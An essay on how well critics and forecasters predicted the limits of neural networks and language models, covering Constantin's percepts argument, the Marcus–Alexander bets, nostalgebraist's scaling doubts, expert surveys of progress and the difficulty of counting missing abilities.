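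In 2017 Sarah Constantin, a mathematician who writes about technology, argued that larger versions of the neural networks of the time would not reach human-level intelligence. She thought that networks learn percepts rather than concepts. A percept is a cluster of similar data points, such as images whose pixels resemble a stick figure. A concept still applies when the raw data changes form. Someone with the concept "man" can use it when the pictures change from 64 × 64 pixels to 128 × 128, but a cluster defined on the small pictures has no obvious counterpart among the large ones.

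Constantin thought that a reasoner needs concepts to handle general statements. To use "all men are mortal", for example, it must settle what counts as a man. Nobody knew how to give consistent probabilities to statements about "all" or "some", and she regarded networks as simplified probabilistic models, so she inferred that nobody knew how to make networks reason with such statements either, though she allowed that networks might be an easier special case. She doubted that networks would work out concepts while their designers had no theory of concepts, and compared expecting this to hoping that enough biological data would produce a cure for cancer. If strong AI arrived within a century or so, she expected it to come from a conceptual breakthrough.

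Later evidence weighs against her doubt about logic. The proofs of 2026 contain many statements about all numbers or all functions of some type, and Lean rejects any step that mishandles them. The networks that wrote the proofs learned to handle such statements without anyone first explaining how concepts work. OpenAI found an early hint of this in 2017, when it trained a network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased.

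Her claim about a breakthrough is harder to judge. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the same year as her essay. Companies later began training these models with rewards and having them write out long reasoning. Constantin counted neural networks as a major advance and several later designs as minor ones, and it isn't clear which she would consider the transformer. Her prediction was also about human-level AI, and people still disagree about whether that has arrived.

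In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin withdrew her 2023 claim that AI was not on track to acquire the "special sauce" of human intelligence. Her reasons had more to do with funding than with percepts. She had assumed that nobody would pay for expensive or unorthodox research, such as robots trained by AI, but investors did. She still thought that current models lacked agency and that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it. The continuing trouble with robots and driving fits her view about the physical world.

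### Whether size cures errors

In January 2020 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, published simple questions that GPT-2 had got wrong. When asked to add one trophy to two, it answered five. Marcus concluded that it was time to consider other approaches. After OpenAI released GPT-3, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a new list of failures. In June 2022 Scott Alexander retested examples from both lists on a newer version of GPT-3. In *My Bet*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he judged that it got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 questions right, and 4.5 of the six GPT-3 questions. Alexander saw a cycle in which critics say that a task requires true intelligence, a bigger pattern-matcher does it, and the critics choose another task.

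In his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the answers had improved but saw "zero qualitative change", because he and Davis could still break the models in the same areas, including physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. Davis also found that the retest could show improvement but not decline, because Alexander had tried only questions that the old version got wrong. Suppose a model answers any question correctly 60 percent of the time, at random. If we ask it the questions it failed again, it will get about 60 percent right, even though the model hasn't changed. When Davis compared the two versions on the full set of GPT-3 questions, the improvement was smaller and some answers had got worse.

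This flaw can't explain the result in *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a LessWrong post reporting that GPT-4 answered all 15 questions correctly. A model with a 75 percent chance on each question would get all 15 right only about once in 75 attempts. The questions were well known by then and may have been in GPT-4's training data, but a commenter who reworded a couple of them got equally good answers.

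Marcus had offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. GPT-4 kept making odd mistakes. A commenter on the same post quotes it giving "third" as the third word of a sentence whose third word was "the". Both men had predicted such mistakes, so finding them couldn't settle the argument.

Marcus and Alexander disagreed about what the mistakes meant. Marcus thought they revealed the absence of a causal model of the world. Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten that people have such models only roughly, as the deepest of many layers of pattern matching, so having one is a matter of degree. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3, and asked whether the child had a world model. One child is very little data, but the example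 shows that silly answers don't prove a mind lacks a part that it could never gain by growing.

Alexander also bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to follow instructions precisely. The bet used five prompts, such as a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat. To win, Alexander needed a model to get three of the five right in every detail by June 2025, with ten attempts at each. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the results over time.

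| Date | Prompts right, out of 5 | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | 1 (Alexander had claimed 3) | A data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | 2 | The same company |
| December 2024 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

Vitor had thought that fully solving this problem would require solving AI as a whole. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but not the general point, because developers can train a model on any publicly discussed prompt. The model that won the bet failed four times to draw five characters that included a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. Alexander had also found a longer prompt that it couldn't follow.

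Marcus cited poor results on ARC-AGI-2 as further evidence, but within 18 months models had improved enough that this evidence no longer held. He also predicted that failures to combine parts correctly would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, which is a year away.

His broader claim has narrowed over time. In 2022 he wrote that large language models were inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world unless developers combined them with symbolic systems. In a later comment on Astral Codex Ten, apparently by Marcus himself, his main claim is that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. He had attached a similar condition to his bet, so he did not invent the narrower claim after the fact. But that claim is much harder to refute, because companies no longer rely on scaling alone.

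### Lower error without new abilities

In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist accepted most of the scaling argument, including that a model with low enough prediction error would have a large fraction of human abilities. But nostalgebraist doubted that each affordable reduction in error makes models noticeably smarter. The abilities that matter might appear only when error is lower than any affordable model would reach.

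The main evidence was a comparison between GPT-3 and BERT-Large, a network 500 times smaller. GPT-3 did only about as well on most tasks, but researchers had trained BERT-Large on each task, while GPT-3 saw only a few examples in its prompt. Either the prompts had hidden most of GPT-3's ability, or making the network 500 times larger had added very little. nost thought nobody could tell which, and compared a fair test to putting food at the end of a maze, so that the animal has a reason to show what it can do.

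A bigger model may also score higher because it is better at guessing what the questioner wants. When another researcher, janus, asked GPT-3 to translate French without giving it examples, GPT-3 often failed because it didn't attempt a translation. Examples helped mostly by making the task clear, since a handful of sentences is too few to teach French.

nost expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine language work, remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and not be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. By November 2021 nost no longer fully endorsed the essay, and added a note about tasks on which performance had jumped suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

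This forecast about language models was wrong, because abstract reasoning, at least in mathematics, is now one of their strengths. Its claim about prediction error may have been partly right. Andriy Burkov, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in April 2025, argued from the disappointing releases of GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 that a larger model is no better unless developers also train it to reason using rewards. Two releases are weak evidence for such a general rule. Training by rewards also starts from a network that has already learned from text, so its success doesn't show that lower prediction error was unimportant. The term "language model" had meanwhile come to include systems with both kinds of training, so nost's forecast could be wrong even if the doubt behind it was partly right.

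### Newer lists of missing parts

More recent lists often include learning from few examples, staying on course through long tasks, and continuing to learn after training. The first, usually called data efficiency, has been a weakness of AI for years. DeepMind's program AlphaStar, for example, reached a top level at the video game StarCraft II only after studying 971,000 human games and playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years.

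*35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* argues that if language models could pick up new ideas from a few examples, they could handle ARC-AGI puzzles. Models can now handle these puzzles, so failure on them is no longer evidence that models lack this ability. They may still lack it, though, since they may have needed a lot of practice to succeed.

*A Bear Case*, from 2025, says that language models still seemed as bad at staying on target as GPT-3.5 had been. Its examples were software agents that broke down on complex programs and game-playing agents that got stuck in loops. Models have since finished every ARC-AGI-3 game, and copies of Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis for a day and a half. The claim is therefore out of date as stated, but a weaker version still holds for work without a clear check on progress, such as running a shop.

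*Large language models are general but not that general* suggests that people may generalise better because they learn continuously from feedback, because they represent images and sounds better, and because of "many other mechanisms that we do not yet understand". The proofs and puzzle scores of 2026 didn't require any model to learn a job over several months, so they don't refute the first suggestion. The last suggestion can't be tested because it doesn't name a specific mechanism.

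*LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) describes a quick change of mind. Its author had pointed out in June 2024 that language models failed badly at certain reasoning tasks, but four months later, after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length, thought that models might well be capable of general reasoning. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) remains sceptical for a different reason. It attributes the limited use of AI in business to missing abilities rather than slow institutions, pointing out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately. It still expects artificial general intelligence within a decade or two.

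### Putting a number on the distance

Several people have tried to estimate how much is missing instead of listing the missing parts. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, guessed that his old field, probabilistic reasoning, had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level ability in 20 years. He then asked researchers who had spent 20 years in other fields for their estimates. At a constant rate of 5 percent every 20 years, the remaining 95 percent would take 380 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

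Claire Cardie, who studied how computers process language, gave one of the higher answers in 2013, saying her field had come 20 percent of the way to human level. That implies it would get there in 2093. Yet GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing in the 2025 inventory by Hendrycks and colleagues. The low answers for robotics have been more accurate so far. In 2014 Aaron Dollar said that robotic grasping had come less than 1 percent of the way, and LeCun was still complaining about robots 12 years later.

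AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied Hanson's arithmetic to his answers and to a larger survey of machine-learning researchers from 2016.

| Who answered | Number of people | Median years from 2020 to human level |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
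| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |

The newcomers' figure is about a sixth of the veterans'. Newcomers may have been too easily impressed, or progress may have recently sped up, in which case they would report a faster rate because they had seen only the fast years. People who answered for machine learning as a whole also implied an earlier date than people who answered for a single branch of it, though the whole can hardly reach human level before its parts. Katja Grace had already noticed a similar conflict in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015). Researchers asked for a date put it 30 or 40 years away, while Hanson's method gave centuries.

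When surveys ask directly for dates, the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which the median researcher gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047. When the question was about the full automation of labour, the median date was more than 69 years later.

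The same review reports a 2025 panel on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent. Some of the doubters wrote that such problems need deep conceptual breakthroughs. At a steady rate over 15 years, 81 percent works out to about 10 percent a year, and 30 percent to a little over 2 percent a year. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, and a solution that early was more than four times as likely under the optimists' forecast as under the doubters'.

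Forecasts of AI test scores have a mixed record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and practised forecasters underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for that year was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. Half of those forecasters expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030. Predicting scores a year ahead makes them somewhat more credible, but it doesn't show that they know which abilities the benchmarks leave out.

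For its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked more directly how likely scaling up current approaches was to produce artificial general intelligence. Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent of whom were academics, 76 percent thought it was unlikely or very unlikely, according to Teun van der Weij's summary. This is strong evidence of what researchers believed but little evidence of how much is missing, because someone who thinks one small invention would be enough gives the same answer as someone who thinks 20 large ones are needed. The answer will also be hard to check later, since "current approaches" means something different each year.

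Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) supposes that the doubters are right and estimates how long the missing advance would take. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*) of lasting another *t*. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the chance of waiting more than three further years for an equally important advance is 9 ÷ 12, or 75 percent, which leaves a 25 percent chance that it comes sooner. This assumes that only one such advance is missing. If two were missing, each with an independent 25 percent chance, the chance of both arriving within three years would be about 6 percent. The estimate therefore depends on the number of missing parts, which is unknown.

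### Two opposite mistakes

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, described the first-step fallacy in 2012, taking the name from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that an early success covers a measurable part of the distance to the goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey is higher up, but getting to the moon requires something other than climbing.

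Enthusiasts are usually the ones who assume that AI research is progressing toward a known goal. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, published in Scientific American, Marcus recounts that a DeepMind executive declared "the game is over" after the company released Gato, a program that performs many different tasks, in 2022. But Hanson's pessimistic estimates rest on the same assumption, because someone who says that a field has covered 5 percent of the distance must know what the goal is and believe that the field's current approach leads to it.

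The fallacy is a mistake in reasoning, so its conclusion can still be true. Some first steps lead to the goal, and much of the progress from GPT-2 to the models of 2026 came from doing more of the same. Judging by early failures is also risky. Dreyfus remarked in 1965 on how badly computers played chess, and he lost to a chess program two years later.

People make the opposite mistake when they decide, as soon as a machine can do a task, that the task never required intelligence. This is the AI effect, which the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. By that definition, no machine could ever count as intelligent.

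People can reasonably change their minds about whether a task requires general intelligence. Hofstadter expected in 1979 that a program able to beat grandmasters would be intelligent enough to get bored with chess. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 but couldn't play draughts, so people were right to conclude that chess doesn't require general intelligence. One commenter on the GPT-4 post defends moving the goalposts more broadly, arguing that because nobody has an exact account of human flexibility, the only available test is to look for important abilities that a model still lacks.

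The new verdict needs a reason, and in Deep Blue's case the reason was that the program could do almost nothing except play chess. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory. He calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but stresses that it depended on Alpöge's guidance, on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that other fields lack. Those are good reasons to doubt that the method will work as well in medicine. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Claude models also write software and play games they have never seen.

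### Why nobody can count the unseen parts

Biologists can estimate the chance that their next specimen will belong to a species they haven't seen. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 beetles at random and finds 30 species, 12 of which appear only once. Each of those 12 beetles would have added a new species if the naturalist had caught it last. Any of the 100 beetles was equally likely to be caught last, so the chance that the next one belongs to an unseen species is about 12 percent. I. J. Good published this method in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's.

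The same method works for tests and abilities only if the tests are a random draw from the abilities there are. In that case, if 12 tests out of 100 measured an ability that no other test measured, the next test would have about a 12 percent chance of revealing a new one. Psychologists choose tests that are short, cheap and easy to score indoors, so they miss some abilities, as a naturalist who collects only by day misses moths. The estimate will then be too low. ARC-AGI's tasks are chosen because machines fail them. A set of tests that leaves out familiar abilities will contain almost only new ones, however few unknown abilities remain, so the estimate will be too high.

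Biologists can also mostly tell beetle species apart, while psychologists disagree about whether long-term retrieval is one ability or two. And even with perfect sampling, the method gives the chance that the next beetle caught will be a new species, not the number of species left to find. A 12 percent chance is consistent with a dozen uncommon species or thousands of very rare ones.

When critics have said that a type of machine can't do a specific, testable thing, machines have often done it within a few years, so a list of current failures is a poor guide to what will still be missing in 2030. But critics who said that the next system would still lack something important have so far been right, and solving every item on a list has never ended the argument. Skills that depend on acting in the physical world have been among the slowest to arrive, so LeCun's examples carry more weight than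 a typical list of chatbot mistakes. This record covers only famous predictions, and forgotten ones might change these conclusions.

Marcus's prediction for the end of 2027 could provide better evidence than most predictions. He will win easily if anyone may search for a picture prompt that fails, since one failure is enough. If someone instead wrote several thousand prompts beforehand and tested 200 of them chosen at random, the failure rate would show the size of the gap for prompts of that kind.
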